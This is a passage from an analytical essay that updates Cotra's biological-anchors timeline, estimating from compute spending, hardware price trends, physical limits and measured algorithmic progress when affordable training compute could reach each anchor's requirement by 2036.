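The growth rates in the last column come from Epoch AI and are roughly consistent with each other. If spending on the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year and computation per dollar grows 49% a year, the run's size grows 5.2-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective also judges that Cotra was close on both spending and price. But most of that record covers the years in which she expected rapid growth. Her forecast of much slower growth from 2025 onwards can only now be tested, and so far spending has grown faster than she expected.

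The price trend covers only about three years, which is weak evidence for a rate that has to hold until 2036. It also mostly reflects a single product cycle. Epoch AI reports that price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell.

In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though larger ones have probably taken place. Another year of fivefold growth would put the record at about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, at a cost of a little over $1 billion.

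### The cost of a run, a cluster and a company's computing

These sums are much smaller than the ones in the news because most headlines are about the cost of building data centres, which are used for years. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A training run that uses the entire site for 100 days accounts for about $2.3 billion of the site's annual cost, which is one sixteenth of the price of the site. A run that lasts a whole year accounts for $8.5 billion, or a bit less than a quarter of the price.

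A company's total spending on computing covers experiments, smaller models and answering customers' requests as well as final training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A $2 billion final training run would take up only 4% of OpenAI's 2026 computing budget.

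Confusing these figures leads people to overestimate or underestimate how large a run companies can afford. Someone who assumes that a company building a $38 billion data centre can afford a $38 billion run will overestimate the run by a factor of 16. People who see that the largest known run cost less than $500 million may not realise that AI companies already have enough computing to train something much larger if they put off other uses.

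### Who pays

Hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest cloud data centres, have done most of the building so far. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts their planned capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for the year, a little over 2% of American GDP. Some of this goes to leases and power contracts for capacity that doesn't exist yet. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports $156 billion of capital spending in the first quarter and an expected total of more than $1 trillion for 2027.

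The hyperscalers have paid for much of this out of their profits, but that is becoming harder. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, growth in spending depends on borrowing, drawing down reserves, or more revenue from AI.

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (a short recent period scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). These figures are unaudited, and it's unclear how long customers will keep spending at that rate. Even so, $105 billion is large compared with the cost of a training run, and the companies' revenue had also more than quadrupled in 2025.

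Lenders have been willing to finance computing before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt financing data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google-designed chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and puts the lease payments towards the debt. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stops paying. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest, while the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee, pays 8.5%.

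Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for the next few years, but the guarantors are suppliers whose own business depends on AI spending, so a sharp fall in demand would hurt Anthropic and Broadcom at the same time. Lenders took only $4.5 billion of exposure to Anthropic without a guarantee. The commitments are also getting much larger. The total in the headline of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* is about five times the combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, although the payments presumably stretch over many years.

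### What the money would buy in 2036

A dollar buys 2 × 10^18 FLOP in 2026. If that amount keeps growing at the recent 49% a year, a dollar would buy 54 times as much computation in 2036. At Cotra's rate it would buy 16 times as much, and at the tournament's rate about 5 times as much.

| Cost of the run | FLOP if price-performance grows 49% a year | FLOP if it doubles every 2.5 years | FLOP if it doubles every 4.1 years | Cluster needed for a one-year run | Cluster needed for a 100-day run |
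|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^29 | 1 × 10^29 | 1.2 GW, $45 billion | 4 GW, $160 billion |
| $100 billion | 1 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^30 | 1 × 10^30 | 12 GW, $450 billion | 43 GW, $1.6 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 1 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^31 | 120 GW, $4.5 trillion | 430 GW, $16 trillion |

The last two columns assume that a gigawatt of computing costs the same to build and run in 2036 as it does today, and that the improvement comes from more computation per gigawatt. If chips become more expensive per watt, as they have tended to, the same spending would require less power.

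A $10 billion run looks very achievable by 2036. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 could already pay for five of them. A $100 billion run would need a cluster that costs between $450 billion and $1.6 trillion. That would be an enormous project, but the upper figure is not much more than the hyperscalers may spend in 2027. A $1 trillion run would take about 3% of American GDP, nearly as much as Apollo. Its cluster would cost several times more than the run, so such a run is hard to imagine unless AI has already made the economy much larger.

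The fastest price trend in the table allows a training run ten times larger than the slowest does, the same gain as spending ten times as much.

### Power, chips and memory

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), the best-known study of physical limits, considers electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (delays inside the training process). It concludes that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. The study assumes runs of two to nine months and finds that a single site of 1 to 5 GW could support between 10^28 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP. By the same arithmetic as above, Colossus 2 could already deliver about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months, so the bottom of that range is feasible in 2026.

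**Power.** The largest training runs of 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 GW, according to a later analysis by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. The power needed for a frontier run has more than doubled each year. If it doubled each year from 2030 to 2036, even the low figure would reach about 250 GW, roughly half of average US electricity consumption, so this growth has to slow well before 2036.

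A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which leaves time for several rounds of construction before 2036. Location is a bigger constraint than construction time. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 GW would be about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. Only the United States and China could easily host the 43 GW that a $100 billion run would need if it lasted 100 days. Stretching the same run over a year would cut the power demand to 12 GW, which is within the range that Epoch AI and EPRI expect for 2030.

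**Chip production.** The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. A year-long run of 10^31 FLOP would need the equivalent of 800 million H100s, or about 530 times the computing power of Colossus 2. To reach that in ten years, a cluster the size of Colossus 2 would have to grow 1.9-fold a year, or 2.1-fold a year if the run lasted only 100 days. Growth in chip production could therefore slow somewhat without ruling out such a run. But it has already slowed from around sixfold in 2023, and several tournament forecasters pointed out that a war over Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, could interrupt it.

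Chip supply also limits how fast a single training run can grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the computing power behind frontier runs grows about 2.4-fold a year, while the world's stock of Nvidia computing power grows 2.3-fold. To grow much faster than that stock for long, runs would have to use an ever larger share of the world's chips. Frontier developers hold less than half of all AI chips, so that share can rise for now, but not indefinitely.

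A chip can do arithmetic only as fast as it receives data, so AI chips use expensive high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, memory made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. At that share, component costs would fall by only 37% even if every other component were free. Price-performance can't keep improving by 49% a year unless memory also gets cheaper or chips get more performance from the same amount of memory. Cotra did not forecast memory prices separately, although she hoped that designs with more local memory would reduce the cost of moving data.

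### Data transfer and the length of a run

If no single site has enough power, a developer can train a model at several sites at once. The sites then have to exchange updates so that they don't end up with different models. For a model of 3 × 10^14 parameters, the size Cotra assumed for a transformative one, sending two bytes per parameter means moving 600 terabytes, which takes 48 seconds over a link of 100 terabits per second. That delay is tolerable if the sites exchange updates every few minutes, but not if they have to do it every second. Faster links, compression and less frequent exchanges all help, so distance is more a matter of cost and engineering than a hard limit.

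Latency is harder to overcome. In each training step, data has to pass through the model's layers in order, and the next step can't begin until the current one has finished. Adding chips lets a developer process more data in each step but doesn't make a step arbitrarily short. Training a very large model for a very large number of steps could therefore take too long, however many chips the developer has.

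Cotra's inputs leave out how long a training run can last. For a company that already owns a cluster, a longer run is the simplest way to train a larger model, since it needs no new chips or power lines. According to Epoch AI, training runs have become 26 to 50% longer each year, and many now exceed 100 days.

This can't go on for long, because waiting has advantages. Suppose a run has to finish by a certain date and keeps the hardware and methods it started with. Starting later leaves less time but gives the developer better equipment. If hardware and methods together improve by a factor of k per year, the run achieves the most when its length is

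**1 / ln k years.**

If price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year and algorithms improve about threefold (the estimate Astral Codex Ten uses), k is about 4.5 and the best run length is eight months. If the developer's budget also grows 3.5-fold a year, k is nearly 16 and the best length drops to a little over four months. Epoch AI used similar reasoning to estimate the longest run worth doing, and considers runs longer than a year unlikely under current conditions.

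Extending a training run from 100 days to a year would increase its compute by less than a factor of four. Epoch AI expects run lengths to grow by only 10 to 20% a year through 2030. If other progress slows, longer runs become worthwhile again, which would make up for a small part of the slowdown.

### Whether spending can keep multiplying

Training computation can't keep growing fivefold a year until 2036 in an economy like today's. Starting from Grok 4, that growth would lead to a run of 2.4 × 10^34 FLOP in 2036. Even if the price of computation fell at the fastest rate in the table, the run would cost about $230 trillion, roughly twice the world economy's present annual output.

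Spending reaches its limit much earlier. If a run cost $400 million in 2025 and the cost rises 3.5-fold a year, it reaches about $210 billion in 2030 and over $700 billion in 2031, by which time it has passed Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP. The cost of clusters becomes a problem sooner, because a 100-day run needs a cluster worth 16 times the cost of the run. On this path, the cluster would cost about $1 trillion in 2029. Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, the compute used in a run grows about 1.5-fold a year, almost entirely because computation gets cheaper. Growth in compute would then fall from 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to about 0.2.

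People have predicted the end of this trend before. *Transformative AI and Compute* cites a 2018 calculation by Ryan Carey, who expected the growth in spending to end within 3.5 to 10 years. The growth has slowed but not stopped, and superforecasters who expected it to stop in 2022 were badly wrong. OpenAI found in 2018 that the computation behind the largest runs doubled every three to four months, and Epoch AI now gives a doubling time of about five months.

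One reply to the argument is that AI could pay for its own growth. Epoch AI's 2025 study *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars and a thousand times the computation of 2025's largest models. It argues that such investments could make sense if AI can automate a significant share of economic tasks. If AI companies' revenue tripled each year, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, and in 2026 it has grown faster than that. The study also lists reasons growth might fall short, including a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and a shortage of chips or energy. A deliberate pause would also interrupt growth.

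Developers could also spend a larger share of their existing budgets on the final run. If the largest runs now use a few percent of a leading company's computing, the company could make them about ten times larger without spending more. It could do this only once, though, and it would have fewer chips to serve its customers. *The Epoch Brief* describes an estimate by two Epoch AI researchers that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. A company that moves chips from customers to training gives up revenue it needs for the next cluster.

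The claim about 2036 doesn't require recent growth to continue until then, because runs would already be large if growth slowed after 2030. If somebody carries out the 2 × 10^29 FLOP run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030, and runs then grow only 1.5-fold a year, the largest run of 2036 would use about 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP and cost around $25 billion. Spending up to Cotra's ceiling would raise this to nearly 4 × 10^31 FLOP if compute prices followed the fastest trend. Cotra's own spending path, combined with today's price and her slower rate of improvement, gives 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP.

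A reasonable central estimate for the largest training run of 2036 is therefore 10^30 to 10^31 FLOP, or 2,000 to 20,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. A crash in AI investment could keep it below 10^29, while reaching 10^32 would take something like the $1 trillion run. The upper end of the central range matches the median of the short-horizon anchor, even without better algorithms. The medium-horizon anchor, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP, is 3,000 times that upper end, and no plausible budget would cover the difference.

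## How better algorithms reduce the computation needed

With better algorithms, a training run of 10^30 to 10^31 FLOP in 2036 could achieve far more than it would with 2020 methods. Researchers know less about this factor than about spending or prices, partly because developers keep their best methods secret. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, because it usually includes better training data as well as better designs and training methods.

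### Measuring algorithmic progress

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers fix a level of performance, such as a score on an exam, and find the model that reached it with the least training computation in each year. Suppose that minimum was 2.43 × 10^24 FLOP in 2020, 8.1 × 10^23 in 2021, and so on down to 10^22 in 2025. It fell threefold a year for five years, so reaching the same performance took 3^5 = 243 times as much computation in 2020 as in 2025.

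Real data are much messier, so researchers fit a trend line and often report how many months it takes for the requirement to halve. If that takes T months, the yearly gain is

**2^(12/T).**

A threefold yearly gain corresponds to a halving time of about seven and a half months.

Multiplying a training run's computation by such a gain gives its effective compute only if the 243-fold saving applies to tasks other than the exam and is the same for large and small runs.

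### How Cotra chose her rate

Cotra's main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* by Hernandez and Brown (2020). They retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019, stopping each one when it performed as well as AlexNet, a leading classifier from 2012. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to reach that performance. Across the six models, the computation needed halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain each year. Hernandez and Brown also reported that the time needed to solve a standard set of linear programming problems on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for 21 years.

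Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress than this, for three reasons that Astral Codex Ten quotes from her report:

- Image recognition has a simple benchmark that many researchers can try to improve on directly.
- Nobody has trained a transformative model, so any fall in the cost of training one has to come indirectly, from work on other tasks.
- A transformative model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

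She assumed that the computation needed would halve every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. She also assumed that progress would level off after a total gain of about 100-fold for the two aggressive anchors and up to 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor. She therefore assigned some of the slowest progress and the lowest ceilings to the anchors that matter most for 2036.

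Cotra acknowledged that these numbers had a weak basis. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, and she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. She expected many readers to change it.

Astral Codex Ten considers this her biggest error. It puts the actual gain at threefold a year, compared with the 1.3-fold it attributes to her, and explains the difference by her choice of benchmark. Matching AlexNet was an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to reduce the computation it needed, while frontier models had much more room to improve.

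Cotra also deliberately lowered her rate from 1.7-fold to 1.3-fold, which accounts for about a third of the gap between her rate and threefold on a logarithmic scale. The other two thirds came from the image-recognition data. Image recognition itself may have been improving faster than her source suggested, because a later study of computer vision by Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), which used a statistical model instead of retraining old systems, found a halving time of nine months.

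She also treated the rate as a single number for each anchor. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research objected that this made the model overconfident, because the rate is uncertain and can change over time.

### Later measurements

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and another standard collection. Their equation extends the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

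**error = (A / N^a) × e^(−pt) + (B / D^b) × e^(−qt)**

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and t is time in years. A, B, a and b describe how errors fall as models and datasets grow. The rates p and q describe how much further errors fall each year when N and D stay the same. The researchers used these values to calculate how much smaller N and D could be each year for the same performance, then multiplied the two reductions to get the reduction in computation.

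The computation needed halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year (range 1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study.

The true uncertainty is larger because developers introduced better methods and bigger training runs at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. The equation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting the resulting bias could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. The study's most quoted figure, a 22,000-fold gain in about nine years, is an extrapolation, and the data do not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain.

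Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of performance. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-5 is about one unit above GPT-4. They then assumed that

**capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,**

where k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared large and small models from the same family, which share a training recipe. This gave an average of 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

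That result depends heavily on k, which the researchers could estimate from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models. LLaMA 2 alone implies a fourfold gain a year, and LLaMA 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain. Including the confidence intervals, the estimates range from no progress to a 50-fold gain. When the researchers estimated k from all models with known training computation, the gain was only about threefold, though they expected this method to underestimate it because some algorithmic improvements are counted as effects of added computation.

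Aaron Scher, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reached a much higher estimate in 2025 by measuring how much less training computation later models needed to match earlier ones. According to Epoch AI, his median was a 16-fold gain per year and his overall best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. This method doesn't need a formula linking computation to capability, but each trend line uses only a handful of models, and a single pair can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training computation, which would be a 240-million-fold gain per year if that rate continued.

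The newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is lower, with a gain of about 2.5-fold a year and a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It combines four measurements, giving most weight to the falling cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. That is the right measure for Tadepalli's question of how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply, but it is only indirect evidence about training.

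The same caution applies to the agreement between some well-known estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months from three sources. One is based on training computation, one is based on the prices of open models, and one is a guess by Dario Amodei.

The table shows what each rate would amount to if it held from 2020 to 2026.

| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
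|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, as summarised by Astral Codex Ten | Older trends, deliberately slowed | 1.3× | 5× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 1.7× | 20× |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running models | 2.5× | 250× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | 2.7× | 400× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 6× | 50,000× |
| Scher | Later models matching earlier ones | 20× | 60 million× |

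Epoch AI's own best guess is that better algorithms reduce the computation needed tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The estimate includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a model that reasons at length. The author admits the numbers might change from day to day.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Part of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Matching an old model with less computation is often easier than improving the results of the largest training run, because the old model can help train its successors. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's output. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT while using about 3% of the training computation. That figure leaves out the computation used to train BERT, whose output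 DistilBERT needed for its own training.

Suppose a developer matches the world's best model two years later with 1/36 of the training computation, partly through distillation. Measured this way, algorithms have improved sixfold a year. But a developer training a new frontier model has no stronger model to learn from. If the methods that still work there are only four times as efficient as those of two years earlier, the gain at the frontier is twofold a year. Over ten years, sixfold annual progress multiplies efficiency by about 60 million and twofold progress by about 1,000, a difference of almost five orders of magnitude.

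The argument about 2036 depends on the rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier, since nobody has a transformative model to copy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes closer to measuring this rate than Scher's estimate does, because its main analysis tracks the frontier and excludes models known to be distilled. The measure is still imperfect because developers don't always disclose whether they used a larger model to train a smaller one.

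Another approach is to hold computation fixed and measure how much performance improves. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer model that took about the same computation to train and does far better on a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI uses the relationship between computation and exam scores in other GPT models to infer that training efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. This is only one comparison, and the newer model may also have learned from larger models.

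*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives a reason to lean towards the lower end. It attributes 77% of frontier performance to scaling, rising to 88% over time as the computation behind the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold. Technical improvements mattered much more for small, efficient models. But the Rosetta Stone results imply a larger role for algorithms at the frontier, where capability rose by 0.55 units a year and about 0.3 of that would have happened without extra computation.

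About threefold a year seems a reasonable central estimate of how fast better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for frontier training since 2020, though rates from twofold to sixfold are easy to defend. The total reduction by 2026 would then be roughly 700-fold, with a range from 64-fold to nearly 50,000-fold. At the central rate, the reduction passed Cotra's 100-fold ceiling for the aggressive anchors in 2024, but her ceiling was for training a transformative model, and these measurements come from other models.

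### Where the gains came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They trained small language models with and without various improvements, such as newer ways of representing word order, and compared how much computation each version needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together produced a gain of only 7.9-fold.

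The researchers then tested whether the gains depended on the size of the training run. They compared the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, the earlier design it largely replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew as both received more computation, from about 8-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the typical large training runs of 2023, they estimated an advantage of about 350-fold. With the switch to the data-heavy training that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended and a few smaller improvements, they accounted for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The same inventions gave a gain of only about 20-fold for a run of 10^16 FLOP.

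On this account, developers got much of their "algorithmic progress" by using a few inventions at ever larger scale, so the measured rate depends heavily on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of growing Transformers that improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs. Compared with a standard Transformer, the series has a constant twofold advantage, so its rate of progress is zero.

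This creates two problems for a forecast that starts in 2020. First, transformers already existed by then, so Cotra's training requirement includes their advantage, and a trend measured from 2012 partly counts it again. The Rosetta Stone estimate has less of this problem because it tracks modern language models. Second, the formula multiplies computation and algorithmic gain as if they were independent. The 63% figure assumes that training runs grow about fourfold a year. If they grew only 1.5-fold a year, as they would once spending could rise no faster than the economy, the same relationship would give a gain of about 15% a year.

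The evidence for this is still limited. The researchers' largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and extending the LSTM results to 2023 requires extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. Their study stops in 2023 and includes no experiments on data or post-training. Epoch AI points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain by scale-dependent inventions.

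In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of the measured algorithmic progress comes from better data, as developers replaced raw web pages with filtered text and with synthetic data written by other models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by comparing advances in model design since GPT-2 with advances in public datasets. In 2019, an open dataset might contain about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, developers could use far more text and train a classifier to select the text that improved a model. Patel and Han found that the data made the bigger difference, but they call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered.

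Some algorithmic gains also make models more expensive to run. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models performed on science and mathematics tests as if they had been trained with about ten times as much computation, but they did this by generating long chains of reasoning before answering.

### Whether the gains apply to a transformative task

Cotra's doubts about applying these trends to a transformative model don't depend on the rate she chose. Even with sixfold yearly progress on benchmarks, the computation needed to train an AI scientist may have fallen much more slowly.

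Ho and colleagues (2025) partly tested her concern that researchers optimise for benchmarks. They divided recent benchmarks into those that leading developers report and those they don't, and estimated each model's capability separately from each group. The estimates were only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. So developers don't seem to be improving only on the benchmarks they report. But the comparison covers just 19 benchmarks, and even the unreported ones are short, well-defined tasks with clear scores.

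Some evidence also suggests that progress depends on separate skills. Anthropic's Claude models are better at coding than their overall capability predicts, and several are worse at working out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models show roughly the reverse pattern. Even so, a single capability score predicts most results well. It also closely tracks how long a software task, measured by the time a human would need, a model can complete half the time. This would be surprising if each skill needed its own breakthroughs.

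The best argument for applying the gains more widely is that general methods have spread from one field to another, as the Transformer did from language to images. Algorithms have also improved quickly in areas with little in common. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper cites a study of reinforcement learning in video games and simulated physics, in which the experience needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months. Measurements at a fixed level of performance can also miss methods that make previously impossible tasks feasible.

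Gains from data are harder to transfer to other tasks. A better filter for web pages helps a model predict text, but it doesn't provide records of how scientists spend months choosing and abandoning experiments. If most recent progress came from data, developers may have to repeat much of that work for tasks with little existing material.

The share of the measured gain that applies therefore depends partly on the anchor. It's reasonable to apply most of the threefold yearly rate to the short-horizon anchor, where most of the training resembles text prediction. For the medium- and long-horizon anchors, the closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning in games, where the score is clear and a model can try again immediately. Cotra's decision to slow the trend is easier to defend for these two anchors, even though she gave them a faster rate than the short-horizon anchor.

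## When affordable computation meets the requirement

The calculations below estimate when the effective compute of the largest training run would reach the median requirement of each of Cotra's six anchors. Because the inputs are uncertain, the results mainly show which inputs matter most.

### The calculation with Cotra's own inputs

Cotra expected the largest run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and her 2020 forecast gave 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for that year. Together these imply a run of

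10^9 × 4 × 10^17 = 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

That was close to Grok 4's 5 × 10^26. Cotra expected developers to spend more than they apparently did and to get less computation per dollar, and the two errors nearly cancelled out.

By 2036, spending that doubles every two years grows 45-fold, and FLOP per dollar, doubling every two and a half years, grows 21-fold:

4 × 10^26 × 45 × 21 ≈ 3.8 × 10^29 FLOP.

The algorithmic gain depends on the anchor. For the short-horizon anchor, Cotra's three-year halving time gives a 40-fold gain between 2020 and 2036. Effective compute is then 1.5 × 10^31 FLOP, just above the anchor's median of 10^31. For the medium-horizon anchor, her two-year halving time gives a 256-fold gain and about 10^32 effective FLOP, which is still too low by a factor of 300.

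With Cotra's inputs, the largest training run of 2036 uses between 10^31 and 10^32 effective FLOP. The largest run to date passes the median of the lifetime anchor in 2027 and the median of the short-horizon anchor in 2035, but it doesn't reach the medians of the other anchors by 2036. If spending doubles every 2.5 years, as in Hadshar's list of inputs, it passes the short-horizon median in 2036 instead.

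In 2021, Karnofsky mentioned scenarios in which enough computation becomes affordable by 2036. These rested mainly on two anchors with a combined weight of 25%, one of which barely met that deadline. Cotra's 2022 price revision would have moved the date for the short-horizon anchor to 2032.

### From anchors to a probability for 2036

Each anchor is a probability distribution over the compute required, so a run that matches the median has a 50% chance of being large enough, even if the anchor is right. The largest affordable run in 2036 is about 900 times the lifetime median, so nearly all of that anchor's 5% weight counts toward the total probability. The run is about level with the short-horizon median, so about half of that anchor's 20% weight counts. This rough reconstruction gives about 15%, plus a few percentage points from the low ends of the other distributions.

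Cotra's best-guess chart shows a probability of 17.4% for 2036, up from 7.7% for 2030. The probability reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, according to Epoch AI's summary. Cotra rounded 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Other figures quoted for 2036 differ partly because they refer to different things. The 18% in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* is close to the chart's best guess of the probability that the computation will be affordable by then. The often-quoted 15% is Cotra's overall probability that transformative AI will arrive by 2036, which she kept separate from the model's output. According to Epoch AI, she thought the model overestimated the probability of early dates because it leaves out unforeseen obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it underestimated the probability of late dates because researchers would probably have found other approaches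 by then. Karnofsky's 10% is his own judgement.

The 45% probability in the aggressive version of her forecast comes from changing several inputs at once, not just from believing the aggressive anchors.

### The calculation with measured trends

The second scenario starts from the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, the gain was 243-fold, so the training run had about 1.2 × 10^29 effective FLOP.

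Astral Codex Ten uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical computation and threefold growth from algorithms. The physical figure is lower than the roughly fivefold annual growth since 2020, but it is a better guess about the future because Epoch AI attributes about a third of past growth to longer training runs, a source of growth that will soon run out. Without that contribution, the past rate of 4.8-fold falls to about 3.4-fold.

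For the medium-horizon anchor, the gap is (3 × 10^34) / (1.2 × 10^29), or 5.4 orders of magnitude. Effective compute grows by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, so the gap closes 5.2 years after xAI released Grok 4 in mid-2025, or in late 2030.

The third scenario follows the same path until mid-2030 and then slows to 3.6-fold growth a year. This could consist of 1.4-fold growth in physical computation and 2.6-fold algorithmic progress. The 1.4 figure comes from the essay *Slowdown After 2028*, which uses it for the years after AI companies' funding stops growing. According to the essay, a $140 billion training system is possible in 2028, but probably nobody will build the $770 billion system that the trend requires for 2030 unless AI becomes much more capable first.

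| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's 2020 inputs | Measured trends continue | Growth slows in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2027 | By 2025 | By 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2035 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | Not by 2036 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | Not by 2036 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | Not by 2036 | 2034 | Not by 2036 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | Not by 2036 | Not by 2036 | Not by 2036 |
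| *Effective FLOP in 2036* | | *10^31 to 10^32* | *3 × 10^40* | *4 × 10^37* |

The middle scenario becomes implausible before 2036. The training run for that year would use 6.6 × 10^32 physical FLOP and cost about $6 trillion, nearly a fifth of American GDP, even at the fastest price trend. The cost passes Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP in about 2033. A run that reached the long-horizon median in 2034 would cost roughly $700 billion, twice that ceiling. If physical compute grew fivefold a year instead of 3.6-fold, training runs would reach even the evolution anchor in 2035, but that result mainly illustrates the danger of extrapolating exponentials.

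The medium-horizon date is easier to believe. In late 2030, the middle scenario needs a run of about 4 × 10^29 physical FLOP, costing around $30 billion. That is slightly more than a single site could probably power by then, but Epoch AI estimates that a network of data centres across the United States could support up to 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

The third scenario best fits the limits on money, power and chips. Spending on the largest run rises to about $25–30 billion in 2030 and then stays roughly flat. The largest run in 2036 uses 2.3 × 10^30 physical FLOP, which is near the lower end of the plausible range for that year and only six times as much as Cotra's own inputs imply. But its effective compute is about 400,000 times higher than what her inputs give for the medium-horizon anchor, almost entirely because of the assumed algorithmic progress.

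### How much depends on algorithms

This makes the third scenario fragile. The next table changes one assumption at a time. It omits the long-horizon and evolution anchors because affordable computation does not reach them by 2036 in any row.

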